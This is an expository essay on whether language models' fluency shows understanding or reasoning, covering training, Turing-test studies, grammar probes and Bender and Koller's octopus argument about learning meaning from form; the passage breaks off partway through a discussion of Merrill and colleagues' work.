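# Does linguistic competence show understanding or reasoning? What language models learn from human text

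## How language models are trained and what the dispute is about

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during training. ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to hold conversations. In their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) report that such models reliably pass short controlled Turing tests, in which a judge exchanges typed messages and has to tell machine from person. Linguists, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about what this fluency shows. Some take it as evidence that the models understand what they write and reason about it. Others think a machine can learn from people's words to produce the right words without understanding or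 reasoning.

The question predates language models. Descartes wrote in the *Discourse on the Method* that no one could conceive of a machine arranging words to answer sensibly whatever someone said to it, as even the dullest person can. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist through simple word substitutions. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) recount in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* that people still credited it with human qualities. Current models suggest that Descartes underestimated what machines could do with words, but the response to ELIZA is a reason to be careful about what we conclude from that ability.

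### Learning to predict text

A language model works on tokens, which are short strings of characters from a fixed list. Some tokens are whole words, and others are fragments that may mean nothing by themselves. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokeniser that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291.

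Training on text consists of repeating one exercise, next-token prediction, an enormous number of times. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "Whisk the egg yolks and slowly add the melted butter", and the network has received everything up to "melted". It outputs a probability for every token on its list. In this invented example, it gives 0.5 to "butter", 0.25 to "chocolate", 0.125 to "cheese", and 0.125 to all other tokens combined. The training program then computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. In base 2, the loss for "butter" is −log₂ 0.5, or 1 bit. If the sentence had ended in "cheese", the loss would have been 3 bits. An optimisation algorithm then shifts the weights slightly to lower the loss. If the shift raises the probability of "butter" to 0.6, the loss on this token falls to about 0.74 bits.

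The network's only feedback is how much probability it put on the token that followed. Nobody gives it a grammar, a dictionary or a definition of butter. Many kinds of knowledge would help to lower the loss, such as that a noun probably follows "melted", that recipes with egg yolks often use butter, and perhaps even how sauces work. Much of the dispute is about how far down that list a network gets.

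When the network generates text, it predicts the next token as it does in training, but with no existing text to check the prediction against. A program picks a token according to the predicted probabilities, appends it, and feeds the longer text back into the network.

Nearly all current models use an architecture called the transformer. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates a token's vector with information from other tokens, weighted by their relevance. Keller and Eisenmann illustrate this with the word "bat". Its vector may start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and may lose the animal features if "baseball" occurs earlier in the text. After the last layer, the network converts the result into probabilities for the next token.

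This stage produces a base model, often trained on trillions of words from websites, books, articles and computer code. Millière and Buckner call a base model highly capable but hardly useful, because it continues text plausibly but cannot reliably follow an instruction. If someone types "Why did my hollandaise split?", the model may answer, or it may continue with more questions like those on a cookery forum.

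### Post-training

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually begin by continuing to train it to predict text, now on example dialogues. People then rank or label the model's responses, and a training procedure makes the kind of response they favoured more probable. A more recent stage is reinforcement learning on checked answers. The model attempts a problem, often many times, and a program checks the results, for instance by comparing them with a known solution or running the code the model wrote. The procedure then raises the probability of the steps that led to success. Models trained this way write a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text, before they answer. Millière and Buckner report that these models consistently outperform ordinary language models on reasoning tasks.

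These stages reward different things. Text prediction rewards matching what somebody wrote, including the mistakes, whereas a checker rewards a correct result even if no person has written a solution like it. Human raters reward answers they like, which may neither match what somebody wrote nor be correct.

Training a language model to predict the next token does not rule out reasoning. Many people argue that it does, because they think a model trained this way can only predict tokens. Millière and Buckner rightly call this the redescription fallacy. The argument leaves out post-training and treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. Rejecting this argument still leaves open whether any model reasons.

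### What current systems can show about text

The mixture of training stages also limits what the successes of current systems can prove. Many of the strongest models process images, audio or video as well as text. Van Duijn and colleagues use "large language model" broadly enough to cover systems that handle pictures, code and commands to tools, and they describe agents, which combine a model with a surrounding program (a "harness") that lets it act, observe the effect and try again. If such a system explains well why a sauce splits, the explanation may come from cookbooks, from photographs of split sauces, or from raters who marked down bad cooking advice. The answer is evidence about the whole training history, and does not by itself show what a learner can get from text alone, which is the subject of many of the philosophical arguments. Likewise, a proof that meaning cannot be learned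 from text alone would settle little about a system that has learned from more than text.

Models trained on restricted text give clearer evidence. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a base model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and case law. They also trained a model with the same architecture on modern web text, using the same amount of computation. The old-text model did about as well as the modern one on benchmarks of basic language understanding and numeracy, but worse on knowledge. Leaving out questions that would be anachronistic in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

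Levine and colleagues then tested similar pairs of models on Python programming, which old text could not have covered. Each model saw a few example programs and had a hundred attempts at each problem. The old-text models did far worse than the web-trained ones, though they improved slowly with scale. Their correct solutions were all either one-line programs or small changes to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that shifts each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the function that undoes the shift by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but the evidence is weak, because a model that copies its examples with small variations would sometimes make the same one-character edit in a hundred attempts.

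The filters also let some later text through, and the model can reproduce some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Still, *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which compares historical models with cutoff years from 1875 to 1930, reports results consistent with the cutoffs mostly holding. Each model needs between 19 and 42 percent more bits per byte (the loss from the butter example, averaged over the length of the text) for writing from after its cutoff than for writing from before it. Modern text influenced the chat version of talkie much more than the base model, because its developers used one modern model to judge its responses and conversations with another to refine its conversational style. After post-training, an earlier, smaller version wrote its responses as listicles.

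Nearly all modern language models learned from web text, either directly or by training on the output of other models. Levine and colleagues also worry that some of what researchers believe about language models may therefore be true only of models that learned from this one source.

### The company that words keep

The idea that text might teach something about meaning goes back to 1950s linguistics. In *Distributional Structure*, Harris (1954) defined a word's distribution as the sum of its environments, meaning the other elements that occur with it and their positions. He noted that "oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in almost the same environments, except in sentences that contrast the two, such as one explaining that an oculist is an eye-doctor under a fancier name. "Oculist" and "lawyer" share fewer environments, since people rarely say that a lawyer has examined their eyes. More generally,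 Harris wrote that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution", and he proposed using the difference in distribution, which can be measured, as a rough gauge of the difference in meaning.

Harris claimed only a correlation. In the same paper, he wrote that we cannot fully define a word's meaning from the words that occur with it, and that meaning belongs to human activity in general, not just to language.

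The British linguist J. R. Firth wrote in 1957 that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". *Back to Bacon*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, calls this the implicit slogan of language-model research. But Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep?*, went back to Firth's writings and found that he treated the company of other words as only one mode of meaning among several. His analysis started from the "context of situation", which includes the people and objects present when someone speaks. A model that learns from text alone has the surrounding words, which are the company Harris had in mind, but it has only as much of Firth's context as the text records.

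Computers later made the idea practical. A program can give similar vectors to words with similar neighbours. In an example from van Duijn and colleagues, "coffee" and "tea" both occur near "drink", "sip" and "brew", so the program places them close together. In 2013 a system called word2vec popularised learning such vectors by training a network to predict a word from its neighbours, or the neighbours from the word. Next-token prediction extends this from a few neighbours to the whole preceding passage, and a transformer adjusts each word's vector to the passage it appears in.

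### Five claims about a sauce

Suppose a user asks a model why a hollandaise split. The model replies that the butter probably went in too fast for the egg yolks to hold it, and that slowly whisking the broken sauce into a fresh yolk should rescue it. The advice is sound, and someone impressed by it might claim any of five things.

1. The model commands the language. Its sentences are well-formed, idiomatic English.
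2. Its words have meaning. "Butter" in the reply is about butter, whatever a reader makes of it.
3. The model has recovered the process that produced its training text. Behind cookery writing lie sauces that split, cooks who tried remedies, and the thinking by which they worked out what had gone wrong. On this claim, training has rebuilt some of that inside the network, beyond what the texts report.
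4. The model understands. It has a grasp of how yolk, butter and heat depend on one another that would carry over to a sauce no recipe describes.
5. The model reasons. It got from the symptom to the diagnosis by steps that support one another, and did not simply retrieve a stock reply.

A person can accept the claims on this list up to any point and reject the rest. Few people who have used a current model would deny the first claim, but someone could accept that the model has learned grammar and still hold that its text isn't about anything until a cook reads it. Another person could accept that the words have meaning, as the words in a printed cookbook do, but deny that the model has recovered anything about how cooks came to know what they wrote. A more generous critic might accept that some state inside the network tracks the proportion of butter to yolk, but still not call this understanding,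 because the same model gives foolish advice when the user replaces the butter with olive oil. Someone could also accept that the model understands but deny that it reasons, since an experienced cook often sees what is wrong with a sauce without inferring anything.

The claims also cannot be ranked so that each one implies those below it. A theorem-proving program takes valid steps from premises to conclusions, but hardly anyone says that it understands the theorems. Evidence for one claim therefore needs further argument before it supports another. The answer also depends on how reasoning is defined. Some philosophers define it as revising one's beliefs for reasons, so on their view a model without beliefs cannot reason, whatever the experimental results. Others require only general procedures that operate on structured internal states, so on their view experiments can settle whether a model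 reasons.

### The camps

Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that whether a model understands matters in practice, though some practitioners consider the question idle so long as the outputs are good. Their example is a doctor to whom a model has suggested an unexpected diagnosis. She consulted the model because the case was unusual, so its score of 95 percent on a medical benchmark does not tell her whether to trust it about this patient. She needs to know whether the model has grasped how the disease's causes, symptoms and treatments are connected or is repeating medical language.

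Among those who take a side, one camp holds that language models only mimic the form of language. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that training on text cannot teach meaning because it leaves out the connection between language and the world. Part of their argument is a thought experiment about an octopus that eavesdrops on a cable. John Searle's Chinese Room is an older, related argument, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he cannot read. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating these systems as human, leans toward the same view. It attributes their outputs mainly to pattern processing, though it does not rule out that some AI systems may have a form of understanding.

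A middle camp holds that models have real understanding, but that it is partial or of an unfamiliar kind. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that current models have substantial functional understanding in bounded domains but lack the experiential understanding that might come with a body and continuous learning. Queloz and Beckmann, also in this camp, argue that a model's answers come from many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality, so its success at explaining something is a much poorer guide than a person's would be to whether it can also predict or diagnose it.

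A last group attributes minds, in the ordinary sense, to language models. According to Millière and Buckner, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever start from the fact that people say, and mean literally, that chatbots answer questions. They argue that answering presupposes beliefs and intentions, so anyone justified in saying that a chatbot answers questions is also justified in saying that it has beliefs and intentions.

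Lists that sort researchers into camps need some caution. Queloz and Beckmann count Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen among the "anthropomorphisers", who apply words like "understanding" to language models without embarrassment. But Millière and Buckner cite the pair for an argument about reference, that a model's words could refer to things in the world if the model counts as part of a community whose words already do. Someone could accept that argument and still think that the model doesn't understand the things its words refer to.

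## Fluent language as evidence of thought

People routinely infer thought from speech. When a dinner guest explains why a hollandaise split, the other guests assume she has thought about sauces. This inference is seldom wrong about people, and Descartes and the mathematician Alan Turing each turned it into a test for machines.

Descartes proposed conversation as a way to tell a person from a lifelike mechanical copy. He allowed that a machine might utter words in response to physical contact, such as crying out when touched in a certain place, but denied that it could answer sensibly whatever anyone said. He thought that reason serves on every occasion, while a machine would need a separate arrangement of parts for each one and could never hold enough of them. Since no mechanism could converse about everything, he concluded that anything that did must have reason. Language models are mechanisms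 that converse about almost everything, so either they have reason or conversation was never a reliable sign of it. Descartes's argument gives us no way to decide which.

In 1950 Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and has to say which is the person. Turing expected that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a separate prediction, although many people take it for the pass mark. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) argues that Turing meant the game as a thought experiment about the power of digital computers, and that practical contests became common only in the 1990s.

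Turing's case for the game rests on equal treatment. If interrogators cannot tell the two witnesses apart, they have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent. But we usually have evidence beyond the conversation. We know that other people have brains like ours and learned to talk much as we did. We also know that a language model learned from an enormous amount of text written by people who were thinking, which could explain why it sounds like them.

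### Turing tests with language models

The most careful test so far is Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. Jones and Bergen instructed all the language models to convince the interrogator that they were human, and gave them some background information. In some games the instructions also described a persona, a young introvert who uses slang and knows internet culture. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that interrogators could recognise a weak imitation.

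They later repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute conversations. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator judged the machine, not the person, to be human. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| System | Persona | Win rate, 5 minutes | Win rate, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 73% | – |
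| GPT-5 | yes | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | – | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | no | 21% | – |

GPT-4.5 beat real people in nearly three games out of four with the persona, but did not do significantly better than ELIZA without it. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.2 also passed the test in Finnish, though only 36 people completed that experiment.

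The interrogators' methods help explain these numbers. They made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. The reason they cited most often for a verdict was the witness's writing style. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Verdicts tended to be accurate when the interrogator noticed that a witness didn't know something, so a model could be identified as an AI because it knew too much.

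Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures how humanlike a system seems, and that intelligence is no longer enough to seem human. They deny that the models won through simple tricks alone, because a winning model has to seem more human than half the real people it faces. But if most interrogators judge by style, a model can beat a real person by having a more convincing style. The results strongly support the claim that these models can pass for people in short chats, but are only weak evidence about whether they think.

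A language model can also pass for a person without writing like one. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave automated judges 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute games. Human judges had correctly identified the person in 55 percent of the pairs, while GPTZero, a commercial detector that uses the statistics of the text, did so in 89 percent. GPTZero may have an advantage from training on output by the same models, and its accuracy was only 59 percent when the machine was ELIZA. Still, the language models' text clearly differed from people's in ways that the interrogators missed.

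### A machine that looks up its replies

The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that even a perfect score on a test of conversation would not establish thought. He imagined a machine whose builders have written down every sensible conversation of a certain length. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and types the next line. Descartes had thought such a machine, with a separate part for every occasion, impossible. It would pass any test of that length, although its builders did all the thinking when they wrote the conversations. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers, as well as on the answers.

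A language model cannot be a lookup table of conversations, because the table would be too big. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an exchange of 100 tokens, the length of a short paragraph, could be any of 50,000¹⁰⁰ strings, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of those strings are gibberish that the table could omit, but even if only two tokens could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ conversations, or about 10³⁰. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights can hold at most 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, far less than a trillionth of a bit per conversation. It could cover that many conversations only by exploiting what they have in common, whereas a lookup table stores each one separately.

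The studies that Millière and Buckner survey agree with this arithmetic. Models memorise some passages of their training text word for word, but they can memorise only a limited amount, and they produce text that appears nowhere in the training data. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, describe a measurement of how much of the text produced by GPT-2, an early model, was new. Its sequences of up to four words had often appeared in its training text, but most of its longer sequences had not.

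Novelty by itself is weak evidence of thought, though. Mahowald and colleagues also show the output of a program that picks each word using only counts of three-word sequences in *Moby-Dick*. Given "The meaning of life is", it continues "gulped and gone, bleeds with keenest anguish". Melville never wrote that sentence, but nobody would credit the program with thought. GPT-2's new sentences are more interesting because they are mostly grammatical.

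Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, draws the stronger conclusion that once we see that models don't simply repeat their data, little more argument is needed to show that they infer. He argues that there isn't enough training text in the world for models to work by copying alone, and that even choosing which stored passage to repeat would be a hard problem of inference.

Ruling out a lookup table does not seem enough to show reasoning, because there are many mechanisms between a lookup table and a reasoner. Millière and Buckner describe a more careful sceptic, who accepts that models produce new text but thinks they do it by interpolation, meaning that they handle new cases well only when these closely resemble the training examples. Failures on slightly altered puzzles fit this view. Block's table is so large that a model must generate its replies from something much more compact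 than a list of replies. That might be a grasp of how sauces work or a large stock of adaptable phrases about sauces.

### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what a system does on a particular occasion, from competence, its underlying capacity. Performance is evidence of competence, but it can mislead in both directions. A model may answer an exam question correctly because the question was in its training text, or because some superficial feature of the wording correlates with the right answer. It may also fail for reasons unrelated to the capacity being tested. For example, Mahowald and colleagues note that GPT-2 appeared to have trouble making verbs agree with their subjects, but a second look showed that it had failed on sentences that people also find hard.

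They also distinguish two kinds of linguistic competence. Formal competence is command of the rules and regularities of a language. An English speaker can tell that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not, and that "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine although "a days" is wrong. Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which draws on reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and social judgement. The sentence "To rescue a split hollandaise, whisk in a cold brick" shows formal competence without functional competence.

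Mahowald and colleagues count the meanings of words, and how they combine into the meaning of a sentence, as part of formal competence. They count general knowledge about the things described as part of functional competence. A speaker with only formal competence would therefore recognise that the brick sentence is an instruction about a sauce, but would have no reason to object to it.

Mahowald and colleagues use the distinction to identify two fallacies. People infer that a system that is good at language must be good at thinking, and critics infer that a system that is bad at thinking must be a poor model of language. They judged the models of the time, up to GPT-4, to be close to human level in formal competence in English but patchy in functional competence. Their judgment of functional competence is now out of date, because it predates the models that developers trained on checked answers.

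### Language and thought in the human brain

Mahowald and colleagues base the distinction on evidence that language and thought are separable in people. Some of this evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity while someone performs a task. A network of areas, usually in the left frontal and temporal lobes, responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, reason logically, read computer code or think about what someone else believes.

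The other source of evidence is aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke. People with global aphasia can neither produce nor understand more than a few words. Some of them can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems, reason about cause and effect, and handle complicated social situations. If those abilities depended on the same brain systems as language, severe damage to those systems should have impaired them too.

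The patients are strong evidence that adults can think with almost no working language. But a sceptic about language models needs evidence of the reverse, that language can be produced without thought. The patients also learned to speak before they fell ill, so language may have helped to build the abilities they kept.

Brain imaging comes closer to supporting the sceptic. In *What does it mean to understand language?*, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026) report that the language areas respond about as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a plausible sentence about walking a dog. They propose that these areas build only a shallow representation of meaning, derived from patterns in how people use words. This representation is still fairly abstract, since paraphrases and translations of a sentence produce similar activity. On their account, deep understanding also requires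 "exportation", in which the language areas pass the representation to other parts of the brain, which then build mental models of the people, objects and places the sentence describes.

Their paper illustrates the difference with the sentence "More people have been to Russia than I have." The sentence reads smoothly, and many readers need a moment to notice that it makes no sense.

The best evidence for exportation comes from studies of people reading about others' beliefs. When a story depends on what a character believes, a network that includes an area above and behind the right ear becomes active. It responds much less when a similar story requires an inference about a physical representation. It also responds to silent films in which viewers have to work out what someone is thinking, so it is not specific to language. The evidence is thinner for most other kinds of content. One experiment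 found that people understood descriptions of motion without any activity in the areas that process visible motion. Casto and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and the lack of an agreed behavioural measure of how deeply someone has understood a sentence.

Casto and colleagues regard early models such as GPT-2 as the clearest examples of systems with only shallow understanding. The brain evidence alone doesn't justify extending this view to every language model. The brain's language areas can rely on other areas for other kinds of cognition, whereas a language model has to do everything in one network, and parts of that network might come to do what those other areas do. Casto and colleagues themselves cite studies in which models trained only on text developed separate specialised parts for language and for other kinds of cognition, without anyone building them in.

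Rothschild thinks language may matter more to thought than the brain evidence suggests. He argues that only AI systems trained extensively on natural language reason well across many subjects. He thinks this is because language leaves out most of the detail of a situation and keeps what people care about, which makes inference manageable. Thirty seconds of poor-quality video take up about 2.5 megabytes, nearly as much as the whole of *War and Peace*, which takes up about 3. If he is right, learning to predict language could be an unusually good way for a machine to acquire general reasoning, even though people can reason after losing their language.

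### Testing a model's grammar

Formal competence is the easiest of these abilities to test. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in 1957 that a statistical model would treat "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse order as equally remote from English, although only the first is grammatical. Researchers now test such claims with minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences in which a single difference makes one ungrammatical. They compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences rather than asking it which one is grammatical.

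BLiMP is a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, such as "The truck has clearly tipped over" and "The truck has ever tipped over". People choose the grammatical sentence in 89 percent of the pairs. Mahowald and colleagues report that one small model reached 86 percent after training on roughly as much language as a child might encounter, so a high score does not require trillions of words.

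Some pairs test whether a model tracks the structure of a sentence or only its nearby words. After "The keys to the cabinet", English requires "are", but a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose "is". Current models usually give "are" the higher probability. They might have learned this because "keys" and "are" often occur together. To rule that out, researchers use nonsense such as "The colorless green ideas I ate with the chair", followed by "sleep" or "sleeps", and models still do well. Millière and Buckner also describe an experiment that trained models only on sentences in which the verb stood next to its subject. The models still made verbs agree in new sentences where many words separated the two.

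These tests measure only the model's output. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a feature from the network's internal activity, can show that the activity contains information about whether the subject is singular or plural. That information might play no part in choosing the verb, however, so Millière and Buckner put more weight on experiments that change the internal activity. In one, researchers erased the information about number and the model became worse at subject-verb agreement, which is good evidence that it had been using that information.

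These experiments are strong evidence that language models have formal competence, at least in English. They also undermine the claim that no learner could acquire syntax from the statistics of text. They don't show that children learn it that way, since children hear far fewer words than most models train on and hear them as speech. Nor do they show that a model understands the sentences it gets right. Mahowald and colleagues report that models were sensitive to the form of sentences like "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" but had trouble drawing inferences from them. When told that the syntax was better, the models could fail to conclude that the semantics was better too. These models are an example of command of linguistic form without the inference that should go with it, which the patients with aphasia could not provide.

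### "It only predicts tokens"

The experiment on number also helps to explain the error in the redescription fallacy. The claim that a model "only predicts tokens" can mean two things. The first is that the network's output is always a set of probabilities for the next token. This is true, but it does not show what happens inside the network, just as the fact that a chess program outputs only moves does not show whether it looks ahead. The second is that nothing happens inside the network that deserves a richer description. This would rule out reasoning, but it does not follow from the training objective, and it is false for grammar. The network learned to represent the number of a subject and used it to predict verbs, although training never scored it on identifying that number.

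The training objective specifies which outputs get a low loss, but not how the network produces them. Many mechanisms could produce the same predictions on the training text, and some would fail on new text where others succeeded. Developers can't always foresee which abilities will result, so Millière and Buckner argue that we often have to study the trained model to find out.

Some arguments from a model's design or training are legitimate. Mathematicians can prove that a given kind of transformer cannot perform certain computations unless people change its architecture or how they run it. One can also reasonably ask whether text contains enough information for a learner to acquire a particular ability. Both arguments identify something the network lacks or cannot do, but the observation that it was trained to predict tokens does not.

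## Whether meaning can be learned from text alone

The best-known argument that text lacks something a learner needs is about meaning. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argue that a system trained only on the form of a language cannot learn what the language means. Form is whatever people can observe of a language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or the movements of a speaker's mouth. In outline, they argue as follows:

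1. The meaning of an expression is a relation between its form and something outside language, above all what speakers use it to communicate.
2. A language model's training data contain only form.
3. A learner cannot acquire a relation between two things from data that contain only one of them.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning from its training data.

A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to achieve by saying something. When someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns a real window. Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that people can use it to convey, and they define understanding as recovering i from e. They distinguish intent from an expression's conventional meaning, which stays the same wherever people use it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) places this distinction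 in the tradition of the philosopher Paul Grice. A listener usually needs both the conventional meaning and the intent. In one of Bender and Koller's examples, a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", and the listener has to work out that this means posing with one hand inside the coat.

Bender and Koller think a learner given only linguistic form can acquire neither kind of meaning. They assume that conventional meanings also connect language to something outside it, for instance by providing a way to test whether a sentence is true of the world.

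Their conclusion doesn't depend on the amount of text or the size of the network. But they exempt systems that also learn from photographs, or from examples in which people have marked that one sentence follows from another, so the argument doesn't strictly cover most current assistants. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) gives a reason to apply it to them anyway. Schüle thinks post-training mostly controls a model's output and leaves its internal representation of language largely unchanged, so whatever grasp of meaning an assistant has comes mainly from predicting text. That was a reasonable guess about training on human preferences, but it is less safe for models that have since been trained at length on answers checked for correctness.

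### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus called O taps the cable. O is extremely intelligent and good at finding statistical patterns, but knows no English and cannot see the islands. After listening for a long time, O can predict B's replies accurately and has noticed that some words turn up in similar contexts. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

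O manages small talk, because its replies only have to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions and asks for suggestions. O has never come across a coconut or a rope and can't try out the design. But the message resembles earlier ones about mangos and nails, to which B often replied "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A may well be satisfied, but Bender and Koller say this is only because A assumes the sender meant something and works out what it might have been.

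Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make them into a weapon. O doesn't know what any of these words refer to, so it can't help. Bender and Koller say O would fail the Turing test at this point. When they gave GPT-2 a similar plea, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!" Bender's University of Washington lecture slides, *Neural language models*, show another response: "The bear is chasing me!"

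Later models do much better. Julian Michael's *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020) reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen got reasonable-sounding advice about bears from GPT-3, though only after careful prompting. This is a problem for the story's prediction, but GPT-3 was trained on much of the web, which is full of advice about bears, whereas O had only two people's conversation to learn from. An octopus that had read the web could know that sticks are light, that rope can bind them together and that bears are strong, at least in the sense that it could use these sentences to answer other questions.

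Michael argues that such results miss the story's purpose. Bender and Koller meant it to show what is missing from O's input, and their argument doesn't depend on O failing the bear test. They still claim that a learner of form would fail *some* sufficiently sensitive test, unlike Searle, whose Chinese Room passes every test. As Michael notes, this claim is very weak. Whenever a model passes a test, a defender can reply that the test wasn't sensitive enough, so the argument's premises matter more than whether a model passes the bear test.

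O faces a version of the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described in 1990. Suppose someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a Chinese dictionary. Each word she looks up is defined by other Chinese words, so she could memorise the whole dictionary without finding out which word means "rope". Harnad proposed connecting some of the symbols to things by other means, such as perception, and building up the rest from those.

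In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues gave this kind of criticism its slogan when they described a language model as a "stochastic parrot", which strings together pieces of language according to how likely they are to go together, without reference to meaning. The phrase combines two claims that need separate evidence. One is that the model's words have no meaning for it, and the other is that it produces them by recombining superficial patterns. The first claim could be true of O without the second, if the patterns O found in the messages were deep and abstract.

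### Meaning as a role among other concepts

Bender and Koller define meaning as something outside language. Anyone who accepts this definition has already accepted most of their argument, so critics have offered other definitions.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that language models capture important aspects of meaning because much of meaning is conceptual role, a concept's place in a network of inferences and other concepts. On this view, knowing what "widow" means is largely knowing that a widow was married, that her spouse has died and that she may remarry. *Language Models Model Language* (Borchmann, 2025) repeats two of their examples, "perpetual motion machine" and "king of San Francisco", which people understand even though neither phrase refers to anything. If a model's internal states relate to one another roughly as our concepts do, they could have this kind of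 meaning even if nobody ever connected them to the world.

Bender and Koller anticipate something like this. They accept that a system might learn relations between sentences and some deeper structure from form alone, as it learns syntax. But they don't call that structure meaning, because it leaves out the use of language to convey intents. This is a good reason to deny that conceptual role is all there is to meaning, but it doesn't rule out that it is part of meaning.

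Ned Block, one of the philosophers who developed the conceptual role view in the 1980s, had doubts about how much it could explain. He defended a version in which a concept's meaning depends on both its role inside the head and its relation to the world. On his account, a model that learned only the first would lack part of meaning. Defenders of the view must also decide which inferences count. If all of them do, a cook who learns a new fact about butter changes what she means by "butter", and probably no two people mean the same thing by it. If only some do, defenders need a way to identify them. The problem is worse for language models, whose inferences differ from ours in ways we don't fully know. Defenders have to say how similar a model's inferences must be to a person's before their words share a meaning.

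Borchmann takes a more radical position. He follows the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak in defining language as the totality of what people say and write. On this definition, text is the language itself, not a record of something that happens elsewhere, so a model that has mastered the relations among texts has learned the language. Borchmann thinks, for example, that a model can use "justice" correctly if it has mastered how the word connects to "fairness", "law", "crime" and thousands of others.

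He may be right about "justice", but his own account contains the difficulty that worried Harnad. Mańczak accepted that most words can be defined by other words, but that the meaning of some has to be taken as self-evident, or the definitions would go in circles. Borchmann also points out that nobody refuses to use a calculator because it doesn't understand what 1 + 2 means. That is true, and it shows that a tool can be useful without understanding, but it doesn't explain how a learner with only text would get the meanings of the words that the others depend on.

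Conceptual role therefore weakens the argument without refuting it. Much of what people call meaning consists of relations among words and thoughts, and the first premise does not rule out a model learning those relations from text. The argument's remaining claim is that text alone cannot connect words to things outside language.

### What assertions reveal

Training data contain only form in a literal sense, but they may still carry information about people's intentions and surroundings, because both affect what people write. Tree rings similarly carry information about past weather because the weather affected how the tree grew. How much of this information text carries is easier to study in code than in English.

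Bender and Koller imagine training a model on all the well-formed Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, without any examples of the programs running. They then imagine giving the model a program and asking for its output. They think this test is plainly unfair, because nothing in the training text shows what a computer should do with the code.

But some of the text does show this. Unit tests are short pieces of code that check whether other code works. A test might set x to 3 and then assert that x equals 3. Programmers mostly write assertions they expect to be true, so a learner that saw enough of them could work out what setting a variable does. Bender and Koller agree, but say that the developer would first have to equip the learner to recognise and interpret unit tests, which they count as partial grounding. It isn't clear why the developer would have to do this, since a model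 that can discover that verbs agree with their subjects might also discover, without being told, that the two sides of an assertion tend to match.

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, investigated how much a perfect learner could learn from assertions. The learner can ask any number of questions about whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, and it must use the answers to build a representation of each expression. A second program, which cannot ask questions, must then use two of these representations to determine whether the expressions have the same value in any given context where both are valid.

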